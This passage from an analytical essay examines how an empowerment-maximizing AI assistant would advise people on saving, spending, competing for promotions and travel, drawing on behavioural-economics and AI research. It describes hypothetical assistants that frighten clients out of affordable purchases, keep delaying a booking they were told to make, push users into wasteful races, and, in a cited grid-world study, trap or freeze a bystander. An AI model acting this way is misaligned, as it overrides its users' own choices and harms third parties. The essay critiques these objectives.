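Everyday spending costs the adviser much less. If she withdraws $40,000 a year instead of $20,000, and we ignore investment returns, she has an extra $200,000 to spend over ten years and the adviser loses $9,000 in fees. An adviser paid this way has a strong reason to keep large sums from leaving, but only a weak reason to discourage her from taking a cruise.

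An empowerment-maximizing assistant, by contrast, has no reason to prefer that one firm rather than another holds her money, and it may well approve of the annuity. But the cruise lowers its score, because she can't get that money back.

The adviser also has reasons to help her spend. US law requires investment advisers to act in their clients' best interest and to disclose conflicts like this one. An adviser who protected a fee by frightening a healthy client out of a cruise she could easily afford would violate that duty, but an assistant that frightened her out of it would be working as designed. The assistant could explain exactly what it was doing, but that would help her only if she then discounted its advice.

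The conflict of interest doesn't determine all of the advice advisers give. Charles Schwab earns fees on some of the money it manages, yet its article encourages retirees to overcome their reluctance to spend. Publishing an article commits the firm to very little, but it suggests that firms see some advantage in having clients who enjoy their retirement. A retiree who distrusts percentage fees can also hire an adviser who charges by the hour and so has no fee-based reason to discourage spending. Changing how she pays for an assistant wouldn't solve the problem in the same way, because the assistant's objective shapes all of its advice.

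Her last protection is that she can take her $1 million to another firm if she tires of being told to wait. Her adviser would then lose the whole fee instead of a small part of it. An assistant that expected to raise her later scores would also have some reason not to annoy her, since it couldn't influence her after she switched it off.

But people leave only when they dislike the advice. In a 2023 EBRI survey that Blanchett and Finke cite, 49% of retirees planned to maintain their savings, 27% planned to increase them, and only 7% planned to spend them down. Most of these retirees would be pleased to be told to keep their money, whether or not they needed to.

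## Would the bias help people who save too little?

An empowerment-maximizing assistant would give bad advice to retirees who already spend too little, but many younger people make the opposite mistake. They plan to save, spend the money instead, and later wish they had kept to the plan. An assistant biased toward saving might help them save closer to what they intended. This is the best case for accumulation bias, because the assistant could help without understanding anyone's goals, as long as its bias offset their overspending.

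### Spending 90 units

Present bias is economists' term for the tendency to give immediate rewards more weight than one's own longer-term plans do. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) illustrates it with an unpleasant job that takes seven hours on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. In February, almost everyone would choose the seven hours, but on April 1 most people would be inclined to put the job off.

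Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), applied the standard model of this tendency to saving. At time t, a person tries to maximize

U = u(c_t) + β × [δ u(c_t+1) + δ² u(c_t+2) + …]

Here c is spending in each period, u is the enjoyment it brings, and δ is the ordinary discount factor. The extra factor β reduces the weight of all future enjoyment. In one of Laibson's illustrations, β is 0.6 and δ is 0.99, so enjoyment one period away gets a weight of 0.594 and enjoyment two periods away gets 0.588. This person strongly prefers enjoyment now to enjoyment later, but hardly cares whether they wait one period or two. Their plans go wrong because each later period eventually becomes the present, and they then give more weight to enjoyment in that period than they had planned.

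Suppose a woman has 90 units of money to last three periods and earns no interest. Her enjoyment in each period is the logarithm of what she spends, so each additional unit adds less than the one before. If δ is 1, the best plan, judged before the first period begins, is to spend 30 in each period.

If her β is 0.7, she instead spends 90/(1 + 0.7 + 0.7) = 37.5 units in the first period and intends to divide the other 52.5 equally between the later two periods. But in the second period she favors the present again and spends 52.5/1.7 = 30.9, which leaves 21.6 for the third.

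O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest judging such cases from a "long-run perspective," meaning what the person would want for her whole future if she were fully informed. By that standard, her spending is as good as 87.8 units spread evenly, so her bias has lost her the equivalent of about 2.2 of her 90 units.

As with the coins, an assistant that only preserved options would have her keep all 90 units until the last period. With logarithmic enjoyment, a period with no spending is infinitely bad. Even if the assistant let her spend 10 units in each of the first two periods and 70 in the last, the result would be only as good as 57.4 units spread evenly. Her loss would rise from 2.2 units to more than 32.

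A planner who wanted to correct her bias would aim for 30 units in each period, and would object if she were about to spend either 37 or 20 in the first. The option-preserving assistant has no such target, so it would object to her spending the twentieth unit as well as the thirty-seventh.

### One ticket and four concerts

Sometimes waiting as long as possible is best, and then the assistant's advice is correct. Suppose the woman has one ticket that she can use at any of four weekly concerts, which are worth 10, 13, 17 and 23 to her. Without present bias, she would wait for the fourth.

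If her β is 0.7, what she does depends on whether she is what O'Donoghue and Rabin call naive, expecting to have self-control in the future, or sophisticated, knowing she won't. If she is naive, she skips the first two concerts because she expects to go to the fourth, which she values in advance at 0.7 × 23 = 16.1. In the third week she gives in and goes to that week's concert, which is worth 17 to her.

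A sophisticated woman knows that she would give in at the third concert. So in the second week she would compare 13 with 0.7 × 17 = 11.9 and go. She knows this too, so in the first week she compares 10 with 0.7 × 13 = 9.1 and goes to the worst concert of the four. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when rewards are immediate, awareness of their own weakness can make people give in earlier, as it does here. An assistant that only explained present bias to her might therefore make things worse.

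If either woman took the advice of an option-preserving assistant, she would keep her ticket until the fourth week and hear the best concert. But suppose the concerts came in the opposite order, worth 23, 17, 13 and 10. She would go to the first one without help, and her present bias would do no harm. The assistant would still tell her to keep the ticket, and if she did, she would hear the concert worth 10.

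### Why savers lock money away

People who foresee their own overspending often want fewer options. Before the first period, the woman with 90 units could lock away 60 and have 30 released in each later period. If she couldn't borrow against the locked money, she would spend 30 units in each period and avoid the loss entirely.

Laibson argues that pensions, houses and other assets that are hard to sell serve this purpose. They pay off well over many years but lose much of their value if the owner tries to cash them out all at once. At the end of 1994, such assets made up more than two thirds of US households' domestic assets. Laibson's model also implies that financial innovation can make people worse off by making their money too easy to reach.

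This is a problem for the defense of accumulation bias, because locking money away lowers a person's empowerment score. If the woman with seven coins locks four of them away for seven periods, and the assistant looks seven periods ahead, her score immediately falls from 3 bits to 2. An assistant that considered only her current score would advise against the arrangement that could help her most.

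An assistant that added up later scores might recommend the lock. Suppose that without the lock she would spend one coin in every period until they were gone. The scores would then total 15.3 bits. If she instead locks four coins away, spends the other three, and spends the four one at a time once the lock opens, the total is 21.9 bits. But the assistant would have the same reason to recommend another lock as soon as the first one opened. A pension that opens at 65 helps a present-biased person because she can spend the money after that.

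### What automatic saving achieves

Employers have tried to correct undersaving for decades, mostly by changing what happens when workers do nothing. In the best-known program, described in Thaler and Benartzi's *Save more tomorrow* (2004), workers agreed in advance to save more each time they got a raise. Participants' average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay over 40 months. The program suits people with present bias because agreeing to save out of next year's raise doesn't reduce their pay today.

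Later evidence is less encouraging. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine US firms that introduced automatic enrollment in a retirement plan, automatic yearly contribution increases, or both. Workers could opt out of either. The researchers compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

A calculation based on workers' first-year contributions and earlier estimates of how many people accept automatic increases would have shown that the policies raised saving by an average of 2.6% of income. The full estimate was 0.6%. Automatic enrollment alone added 0.6%, and automatic increases added 0.2% at firms that already had automatic enrollment.

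The effect shrank partly because many workers who weren't enrolled automatically soon caught up on their own. In a larger group of 21 firms, only 43% of workers accepted the first automatic increase, and 29% accepted the third. People who changed jobs also cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts. Nine firms are a small sample, and workers at other companies accept the increases more often. Even when Choi and colleagues assumed those higher rates, the two policies together added only 1.1% of income.

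They also describe a model in which present bias makes people slow to opt out of automatic saving, so they save more at first, but also makes them spend the money once they can withdraw it.

Someone who has just left a job and received a form offering $6,000 in cash would often benefit from an assistant's reminder that the money was for retirement, even if the assistant gave it for the wrong reason. However, the default plans stop raising contributions at a maximum, which ranged from 6% to 15% of income at the firms in the study, while an empowerment-maximizing assistant would keep recommending higher contributions.

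It is less clear how many people need this help. Scholz, Seshadri and Khitatrakun (2006), in *Are Americans Saving "Optimally" for Retirement?*, calculated how much wealth each household in a national sample of older Americans should have had in 1992. Their model included each household's past earnings, its pension and Social Security benefits, and the risks of medical bills and a long life. Fewer than 20% of households had less than this amount, and the shortfalls were generally small.

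These households had pensions and Social Security to make up for weak self-control, so the result doesn't show that people save enough when left alone. It is also weak evidence about people who were in their twenties in 1992 or are in their twenties now. But a push to save more would have moved most households in the sample away from their target.

### People who struggle to spend

Some people have to force themselves to enjoy their money. Kivetz and Simonson (2002), in *Self-Control for the Righteous*, asked travelers at an airport which prize they would want if they won a lottery. They could choose a luxury, such as a massage, a gourmet dinner or a cruise, or cash worth at least as much. Across 15 versions of the question, a median of 24% chose the luxury.

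This choice makes no sense if we only count options, because the cash could buy the dinner or something else. Many of these travelers explained that they wanted to be sure they didn't spend the prize on necessities. In one comparison, 25% preferred a $70 massage or facial to $80 in cash, but only 9% preferred $70 of groceries to the same cash. When other participants chose between the two $70 prizes, 63% took the groceries. People seem to have given up the cash because they expected to spend it on necessities.

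In a real lottery for women at an airport, 18% chose a spa treatment over a larger amount of cash when the drawing was a week away, and 36% did when it was 14 weeks away. This is the reverse of present bias, since the women found it easier to commit to the spa treatment when giving up the cash was further off. An empowerment-maximizing assistant would tell all of them to take the cash.

People may also come to regret their restraint. In *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006), Keinan and Kivetz, who use "hyperopia" to mean excessive farsightedness, asked 63 travelers and park visitors to recall a choice they had made between work and pleasure. Those who had chosen work rated their regret at 2.0 on a seven-point scale if they had made the choice the week before, and 3.4 if they had made it at least five years earlier. Among those who had chosen pleasure, regret was lower for the older choices, at 1.4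 compared with 2.2.

In another of their studies, students who thought about the previous week's winter break mostly wished they had studied, worked or saved more, while those who thought about the previous year's break mostly wished they had enjoyed themselves more. The regret about not having enjoyed themselves was even stronger among 24 alumni looking back forty years.

These samples are small, and the people recalling old decisions may have remembered different kinds of decisions. Later regret also isn't always wiser. Someone who has had a comfortable career can easily wish she had studied less at 20, because she no longer has to worry about how studying less might have turned out. Still, the results show that an assistant could get opposite answers from the same person depending on whether it asks how she will feel tomorrow or in forty years. In two field experiments in *Remedying Hyperopia*,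 Keinan and Kivetz found that shoppers who thought about their long-term regrets bought more pleasurable things and spent more.

### The cost of keeping a pleasure for later

More time to use something can make people less likely to use it. CUBIC's *#80 Someday Never Comes* describes five experiments by Suzanne Shu and Ayelet Gneezy, who found that people on two-week visits to a city saw more of its sights than people who had lived there for a year. They also gave students café certificates. Ten of the 32 whose certificates lasted three weeks used them, compared with two of the 32 whose certificates lasted two months.

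An assistant that counted options would recommend the two-month certificate because it allows everything the shorter one does and more. People make the same mistake about their own behavior, since those given more time expect to be more likely to use the certificate. Related research by Shu and Sharif, reported in UCLA Anderson Review, suggests that people save a good bottle of wine or a free concert pass for a perfect occasion that may never come.

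Putting off a pleasure can also make it harder to return to. In *Lost time undermines return behavior*, Hagen and O'Brien (2025) had 200 students think of a close friend and then choose between sending the friend a note of gratitude and doing a dull task. Of those thinking of a friend they had contacted recently, 55% wrote the note, compared with 41% of those thinking of a friend they hadn't been in touch with for a long time, typically about a year. The second group was also less happy afterwards.

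The difference among students barely reached statistical significance, but Hagen and O'Brien found it again in an experiment with 1,000 adults. 63% chose to text a friend they had texted recently, and 46% chose to text one they hadn't texted for a long time. The participants had confirmed feeling equally close to both friends. People seem to delay like this partly because, after a long gap, they want the return to be special enough to make up for the wait.

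If an assistant says "not yet" each time the woman considers a concert, then after a year without music she may be less willing to go to an ordinary Friday concert than she was at the start. The assistant could mistake her reluctance for a loss of interest.

People can also keep earning after they have more than they can use. Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Overearning*, tested this with a short experiment modeled on a working life. In the first half, participants could listen to music or interrupt it with an unpleasant noise, and they earned a chocolate each time they had chosen the noise a set number of times. In the second half, they could only eat the chocolates. They knew from the start that they couldn't take any uneaten chocolates with them and that their only aim was to be as happy as possible (Bownds, 2013).

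The participants still earned more than was good for their happiness. *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* (Association for Psychological Science) reports that four chocolates was the best number to eat. In a later study, participants had already earned 12 when the researchers told some of them to stop.

Hsee and colleagues call this "mindless accumulation," in which people work until they are tired rather than until they have enough. Chicago Booth's *Why You're Working Too Hard* explains that the researchers designed the experiment to remove the usual good reasons for earning more, such as retirement, emergencies and heirs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can overearn, but it can't show how often they do in ordinary life, where those reasons are usually present. The stakes were also low, because participants were earning chocolate.

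### How hard a push would help

Three quarters of the travelers took the cash, and Kivetz and Simonson acknowledge that many people overspend, so these findings don't show that most people are too careful with money. Because some people save too much and others too little, the effect of a push toward saving depends on who gets it and how strong it is.

Suppose an assistant's advice multiplies the weight that people put on later periods by 1.43, which fully corrects a β of 0.7. For five people who each start with 90 units, the table shows how many units, spread evenly, would be as good as what each person ends up with. Like the original example, these figures are an illustration and not a published result.

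| Weight on later periods | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 67.5 | 78.0 |
| **0.7** | 87.8 | 90.0 |
| **0.9** | 89.8 | 88.9 |
| **1 (no bias)** | 90.0 | 87.9 |
| **1.43 (too much weight on the future)** | 87.9 | 82.0 |

The push helps the most biased person far more than anyone else. Without it, she spends about 56 units in the first period and has only 8 left for the last. If everyone else were unbiased, the assistant would do more good than harm overall as long as at least about one person in six were like her.

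This is a serious argument for a uniform push, and published work supports it. According to Choi and colleagues' summary, *Optimal Illiquidity* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that if present bias varies enough from person to person, the best savings system locks up a large share of people's wealth until retirement. But most households in the 1992 data had small shortfalls or none, which suggests that few of them resembled the person in the top row.

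The push also has to stay within limits. For the woman with a weight of 0.7, an assistant that slightly more than doubled her concern for the future would leave her no better off than having no assistant. For someone with a weight of 0.9, an increase of about a quarter would be too much. Nothing in the empowerment objective keeps the push below these levels, and a more persuasive assistant would exceed them more easily. Ordinary AI financial advice also tends to favor saving, so some of the push may already be present.

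A mild bias toward saving would therefore suit an assistant for people who have shown that they overspend by their own standards, such as someone who asks for help after emptying a retirement account three times. It would be a poor default for users in general, and it would harm people who already find it hard to spend.

One person may need encouragement to indulge less in some ways and more in others. Kivetz and Simonson point out that the same people may want to resist some temptations, such as smoking or sleeping late, and also to take more vacations or eat at better restaurants. A man who spends $400 a month on takeout he barely enjoys, and who hasn't had a vacation in six years, would benefit from advice to cook at home. An empowerment-maximizing assistant would give him that advice, but it would also advise him against spending the savings on a trip.

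## What happens when many assistants compete for rank?

If an assistant persuades a woman to save more, her neighbor can usually save more too, but if she gets a promotion, the colleague who also applied does not. Her assistant's objective includes the options she gains from the new job but not the options her colleague loses. If everyone has such an assistant, each could improve its own user's chances, and the combined advice could still leave all the users worse off.

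Economists call such things positional goods, meaning goods whose value depends heavily on how they compare with what other people have. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) credits the term to Fred Hirsch's 1976 work and illustrates it with two choices. In the first, you can live in a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000, or in a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. In the second, you can have four weeks of vacation where others have six, or two weeks where others have one, and most people take the four weeks. Housing is therefore more positional than vacation.

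Frank compares the result to an arms race. Two rival countries each want more weapons than the other, so both keep building them and end up no safer, with less to spend at home. In the same way, people work longer to pay for bigger houses and have less time off. If they cared as much about their rank in vacation as about their rank in housing, there would be no race, because falling behind in one would cancel the gain from getting ahead in the other.

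An empowerment-maximizing assistant would value a promotion far more than free time, because a promotion can open many options, while free time adds none once a person is rested enough to work. The assistant doesn't need anything like envy to compete for rank. Frank argues that envy is not the main cause of such competition even among people, since many practical rewards depend on rank. For example, a family that spends less on housing than its neighbors may have to send its children to a worse school.

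### Ten hours each

Suppose the woman and a colleague apply for the same small promotion. It is worth as much to each of them as 16 hours of free time, and each has 10 free hours before the deadline. Each person's chance of getting it equals their share of the total preparation. If she prepares for x hours and he prepares for y, applying is worth this many hours to her:

16 × x/(x + y) − x

If he prepares for four hours, her best choice is also four. A fifth hour would raise her chance from 50% to about 56%, a gain worth only 0.9 hours to her. So both stop at four, and each comes out four hours ahead on average. This already wastes some time, because one hour each would also have given them even odds.

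Suppose each of them has an assistant that scores only the chance of winning. Every additional hour raises that chance, so both assistants recommend using all 10 hours. The odds are still even, and both people are two hours worse off than if neither had applied. All the figures for this contest are illustrative, not published results.

| | Her hours | His hours | Her chance | Value to her, in hours | Value to him, in hours |
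|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No assistants** | 4 | 4 | 50% | 4 | 4 |
| **Only she has one** | 10 | 2.6 | 79% | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| **Both have one** | 10 | 10 | 50% | −2 | −2 |

In the middle row, he knows how much she is preparing. He cuts back because each hour he prepares now improves his chances by less. She usually gets the promotion, but gives up so much time for it that she would have been better off without the assistant.

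The race may still be hard to avoid, even though nobody who values their time should want this assistant. Promotions are easier to see than lost evenings, so anyone who compared results would find that people with the assistant beat people without it about four times in five, and might well get one too.

More applicants increase the waste. If ten people who value their time compete for the same promotion, each prepares for 1.44 hours, or 14.4 hours in total. Ten people who follow their assistants spend a total of 100 hours competing for a promotion worth 16 hours.

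### Are people already in such races?

Economists disagree about how much people care about rank. In a 1998 survey by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, about half of respondents said they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. *Mea Culpa*, a blog post on later surveys, quotes a Swedish study that found income and cars highly positional (valued by comparison with what others have), unlike leisure and car safety. But it also quotes a study that found vacation considerably positional, which would weaken Frank's argument that people sacrifice time off to compete for bigger houses. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* rejects the survey evidence and argues that people's actual choices show they care more about real income than relative income.

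This dispute matters more for Frank's argument than for the assistants, because two people who don't care about rank still can't both have the same promotion. So it is more useful to look at how people behave when places are scarce.

The best-known example concerns American parents. *The Rug Rat Race* (Ramey and Ramey, 2010) combined 13 time-use surveys from 1965 to 2008. From the mid-1990s, mothers without a college degree increased their childcare time by more than four hours a week, and mothers with one by more than nine. According to a news release about the study, *Women caught up in 'rug rat race'*, the nine hours came out of the mothers' own leisure. At market wages, the increase for all parents was worth over $300 billion a year.

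Ramey and Ramey attribute much of the increase to competition for places at good colleges. In their model, college-educated parents are better at preparing their children for admission. While places are plentiful, the last ones go to the children of less educated parents, and the standard for admission stays low. When places become scarce, college-educated parents compete with one another for the last ones and drive the standard up. An assistant that gave a parent's free time no weight would have a similar effect, because its users would act as though the time they spent on preparation had no value to them.

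As evidence, the paper compares the United States with Canada, which has no steep ranking of universities. Childcare time among educated Canadian parents changed very little over the same period. Within the United States, college-educated mothers spent more time on childcare in states with more competition for college admission.

Researchers have established that childcare time increased, but not why. In a comment published with Ramey and Ramey's paper, the economist Erik Hurst points out that the gap between more and less educated mothers was widest when the children were youngest, falling from 9.4 hours a week when the youngest child was under five to one hour when the youngest was 13 to 17. Parents competing for college places might start early, but it would be odd for the gap to nearly disappear by the time their children applied.

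Hurst also reasoned that the race should be milder in states with an elite public university, since these universities favor local students. But between the early 1990s and 2003, the gap grew more in those states, by 2.8 hours compared with 1.7 hours elsewhere. Hurst suggests that richer parents may simply choose to spend more time with their children, or that teaching children skills may now benefit them more.

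In a second comment, Daniel Sacks and Betsey Stevenson accept that competition may play some part but estimate that it explains at most a modest share of the increase. They distinguish between the possible causes. The extra hours are mostly a waste if parents are racing, an investment if parents are teaching their children useful things, and closer to leisure if parents enjoy the time. The childcare figures can't separate these causes well enough to show how much time races for rank already waste.

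### A box in the hallway

An assistant can also take options away from other people when resources aren't scarce. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, using grid worlds with an assistant, a user and a bystander. The user and the bystander each earned a reward for reaching a goal square, in some versions after collecting a key. They could stand on the goal at the same time, so both could succeed.

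The assistant acted to increase only the simulated user's empowerment. Because it had no information about the user's plans, it calculated empowerment by assuming the user moved at random and measuring how strongly the user's actions affected where the user ended up. The researchers calculated a simulated bystander's empowerment in the same way and compared it with the bystander's empowerment when the assistant acted at random.

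In one layout, boxes trapped the user in a corner, and the bystander's only way out was a narrow hallway. The assistant freed the user but pushed a box into the hallway, trapping the bystander. The user would have been just as well off if the assistant had stepped aside without pushing the box. The assistant could have pulled the box back later, but its objective didn't reward doing so.

In another layout, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps at a time. It learned to do this more often during training, probably because people in these worlds can't walk through each other and a frozen bystander is less likely to get in the way. The bystander lost empowerment in all four example layouts. It also lost empowerment when the assistant used other measures of the user's options, including the method from Du and colleagues.

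Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the hallway layout by moving the key and the goal, and the bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway itself, where the assistant couldn't block it with the box. The researchers had designed the layout with a bottleneck and a trapped user, so the rate of at most 56% in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, a later version of the study with randomly generated layouts, is probably a better guide.

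The most direct remedy is to have the assistant maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out, this assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect on it in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant that served only them. This approach would also be hard to scale, because the assistant would need to know what every bystander can do.

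The user's loss matters if people choose their own assistants. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, a conference abstract by the same team, gives the example of care, where an assistant may share a home with a patient, a caregiver and relatives. A family might gladly accept a robot that helps the patient a little less and stays out of the caregiver's way. Two people competing for a promotion have less reason to accept that compromise. Because there is only one job, they also face a bottleneck that rearranging boxes would not remove.

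### Adding up everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham designed their objective for whole populations. Their assistant first calculates each person's goal-attainment power, I, in bits, and then combines these numbers into a total, P:

P = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξ × I))

The parameter ξ sets how strongly the total favors people with little power. Each extra bit a person gains adds less than the one before, so P is higher when people have similar amounts of power. With ξ equal to 1, taking away a person's last choice between two options, which lowers their power from 1 bit to 0, outweighs any gain to one other person who starts with 1 bit. With ξ equal to 2, it outweighs any combined gain to three such people.

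An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, works out some milder trades for ξ = 1. If two people each have a large and equal number of options, taking one option from the first is worthwhile only if the second gains at least two. If the second person already has twice as many options as the first, the gain must be at least five.

Heitzig and Potham did not study how people affect one another's power, as they do in a race, but the formula can be applied to the promotion. Suppose the woman and her colleague each have 2 bits of power, the promotion adds 2 bits, and ξ is 1. Whichever of them gets it, the sum is 2⁻⁴ + 2⁻² = 0.3125, and P is about 1.68 bits. An assistant that maximizes P therefore has a reason to ensure that someone gets the promotion, but no reason to push either of them to prepare for longer.

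If her colleague already had 3 bits, P would be 2.42 if she won and 1.83 if he won. The assistant would then help her and might discourage him, which he probably didn't expect when he asked it for advice. But two assistants with this objective would at least be working toward the same result.

This would stop the race, but without giving any value to the free time the race uses up. P is the same whether the two of them spend zero hours preparing or 10, as long as preparing doesn't change what they can do afterwards. If they could earn money in those 10 hours, an assistant maximizing P would tell both of them to stop preparing and go to work. They would be richer than if they had raced, but with no more free time.

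### Gains that everyone can share

Much of what an empowerment-maximizing assistant would recommend takes nothing from anyone else. If the woman learns Portuguese, her neighbor can learn it too, and each then has one more person to talk to. A town where more people know first aid is safer for everyone. If assistants led millions of people to learn useful skills and build up savings, the benefits could easily outweigh some wasteful competition for the best jobs.

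Preparing for a contest can be useful. Ramey and Ramey acknowledge that parents may not consider how much other people gain from a well-educated child. In that case, parents would do too little to educate their children without competition, which could push them closer to the right amount.

The assistants add six hours of preparation per person to the competition for the promotion without changing anyone's odds. Those hours are worthwhile only if each produces something worth more than an hour of free time, either to the applicant or to someone else. This is probably true for a nurse who spends them learning to recognize sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), but not for an applicant who rewrites a résumé for the ninth time. The assistants would recommend whichever did more for the applicant's chances, so whether the hours are worthwhile depends on how well employers select for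 useful skills.

Savings are usually less positional than jobs, since one person's bank balance doesn't reduce another's. They become more positional when people use them to bid for something in limited supply. Suppose everyone takes the course that raises their savings from seven coins to 15. The concert hall can't add seats, so the ticket price rises from one coin to two. The woman can now hear seven concerts, the same number as before the course, so her empowerment is 3 bits instead of the 4 her assistant promised. But if she alone had skipped the course, her seven coins would buy only three concerts, for 2 bits. Each assistant is therefore right to recommend the course to its own user, even though the users together gain nothing.

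Houses near good schools are a more familiar example. For most other things, suppliers can respond to higher demand by producing more, and people keep most of the benefit of saving.

### Would a tax help?

Frank's best-known remedy for positional races is a consumption tax that rises steeply with household spending. In the 2005 paper, he compares such taxes to pollution charges. *Are Positional Externalities Different?* defends government action on positional races with John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. It argues that many of these races meet this test because they impose real economic costs on people who can't easily avoid them.

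Frank is most concerned about races in spending. When the richest households build larger houses, they change what those just below them consider acceptable, and the effect passes down the income scale. The median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the increase that standard theories predict. An empowerment-maximizing assistant might even slow this race, because it would discourage people from paying for extra rooms that add nothing to their options.

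A consumption tax would do little to slow a race to accumulate wealth. It falls on concerts and trips, which the assistants already discourage, and doesn't tax savings until people spend them. An income tax is better targeted, because it reduces the value of a promotion. If it took half of that value, two people who valued their time would each prepare for two hours instead of four. But their assistants would still recommend 10 hours, because the tax doesn't change how preparation affects the chance of winning.

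The same problem would limit the effect of a partial lottery. If the employer chose at random half the time, people deciding for themselves would again cut back to two hours, but the assistants would still recommend 10 if the extra hours improved the odds at all.

Ramey and Ramey suggest adding places at good colleges or giving more weight to things that parents can't influence. Adding places would reduce the number of people who lose out. Changing the weights would be effective against the assistants only if preparation could no longer improve anything being judged. Limiting preparation would be more reliable. If the employer replaced a portfolio that takes 10 hours with a test that allows only two hours of work, the woman and her colleague would still have even odds, and each would save eight hours.

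## Can the objective be changed to allow spending?

The penalty on spending comes from the assistant's own objective, and researchers have proposed several ways to change that objective. One test for each proposal is whether the changed assistant would help a woman spend her savings on a year of travel that gives her nothing she can use afterwards. An assistant that helps only because she might meet an employer on the trip fails the test. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative unless they come from a named paper.

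### Matching the person's patience

The discount factor is the easiest thing to change. Cannell suggested matching it to the person's own patience, so that the assistant would give up some distant options for nearer ones.

Suppose the woman can have either a voucher for any one of four concerts this year or a bond that will buy any one of eight concerts in ten years. The voucher gives her 2 bits now, and the bond gives her 3 bits later. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, the bond is worth 3 × 0.99¹⁰ = 2.7 bits today, so the assistant recommends the bond. With a factor of 0.95, it is worth 1.8 bits, and the assistant recommends the voucher.

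Changing the discount factor is an improvement for someone who wants to hear music soon, but it doesn't give the concert itself any value. The assistant still values the voucher for the choice it offers, and she loses her 2 bits when she uses it.

Heitzig and Potham use two discount factors. The person's factor makes a goal count for less the longer it takes to reach, while the assistant's sets how much the person's later power counts compared with their power now. In an appendix, they describe a version in which the assistant's factor differs from person to person and could reflect life expectancy. This assistant would give less weight to options that a 75-year-old may not live to use. It would object less to her spending but would still assign no value to it.

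The designer also has to decide whether the assistant should match the patience the woman shows in her behavior or the patience she would endorse on reflection. An assistant that copies her behavior also copies her present bias, so it will agree with her when she overspends. To match the patience she would endorse, it first has to find out what that is.

### Counting goals instead of states

Goal-attainment power changes what the assistant counts. For each possible goal g, Heitzig and Potham define how well a person in state s could attain it:

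C(s, g) = 1 if the goal already holds in s

C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′, if it doesn't

C is 0 if everything ends without the goal being reached. The average assumes that the person is pursuing g and that the assistant behaves as it actually will. Because γ is the person's discount factor, C is the chance of attaining the goal, reduced for delay. The person's power, in bits, is then

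I(s) = log₂ (sum over all goals of C(s, g)^ζ)

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favors reliable options over uncertain ones. With ζ = 2, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, two goals that the person can attain for certain give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits.

Suppose the woman can afford one of four trips, each one step away, and γ is 0.99. Before she chooses, each trip contributes 0.99² = 0.98, so her power is log₂ 3.92 = 1.97 bits. After she takes one, that trip contributes 1 and the others contribute nothing, so her power is log₂ 1 = 0. Empowerment would fall by almost the same amount, from 2 bits to 0.

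The result changes if the list includes goals she has already attained. Suppose she has raised a child, finished a degree and learned to swim, and all three still count. The trip then lowers her power from log₂ 6.92 = 2.79 bits to log₂ 4 = 2 bits, a loss of 0.79 bits instead of 1.97.

Her past makes the loss smaller only because the measure is logarithmic, so losing the same three trips lowers her score less when the total is larger. But taking the trip also raises its own contribution from 0.98 to 1. If it closed off nothing else, her score would go up, whereas empowerment does not count what she has already done.

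The modeler chooses whether goals already attained count. Heitzig and Potham require every state to satisfy at least one goal, so the person has always attained something. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead assume, for their proofs, that no goal has been attained at the start. If an assistant used this assumption to score her after the trip, she would score the same as someone who could never attain anything.

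An assistant that maximizes goal-attainment power also limits how many options it offers. Heitzig and Potham model a person who sometimes picks the wrong item from a menu, and does so more often when the menu is longer. The number of items that maximizes goal-attainment power is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. An assistant that maximized empowerment would make the menu as long as possible.

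With β equal to 3 and ζ equal to 2, a menu of 19 items scores highest. Under the same model, she would pick the item she wants from that menu only 53% of the time, compared with 83% from a menu of five. The longer menu still scores higher, 2.40 bits to 1.80. Adding options eventually lowers the score, but only well after a person who cares about getting what she wants would have stopped adding them.

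### Asking once, then obeying

The most encouraging result for someone who has decided to spend is about how the assistant handles orders. Heitzig and Potham describe a person who wants it to do either A or B and, when asked which, gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The assistant chooses in advance how many confirmations to require, and it starts again if any answer disagrees with the others.

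With γ equal to 0.99, their formula gives the person a discounted chance of 0.891 of getting the right result if the assistant acts on the first order. One confirmation raises this to 0.964 by catching most mistakes. A second lowers it to 0.958, because the delay and the extra chances to answer wrongly outweigh the mistakes it catches. The assistant therefore asks once and then obeys. (An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, gives two confirmations for the same settings, but the later formula supports one.)

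A good travel agent would ask "are you sure?" once before booking a nonrefundable year of travel. The assistant obeys because the woman's power depends on how it will respond to her orders. If it never booked anything, she couldn't take any of the trips, and her score would be low from the start.

However, the proof assumes that the assistant has committed to act after a fixed number of confirmations. Without that commitment, if it books the trip now, she has 0 bits at the next step, but if it waits one more step to book, she still has nearly 2 bits in the meantime. It faces the same choice at every step, so it always has a reason to delay the booking.

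Heitzig and Potham argue that the assistant would choose to make binding commitments, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. But in their proof, the assistant commits to what it was going to do anyway, which might include stalling.

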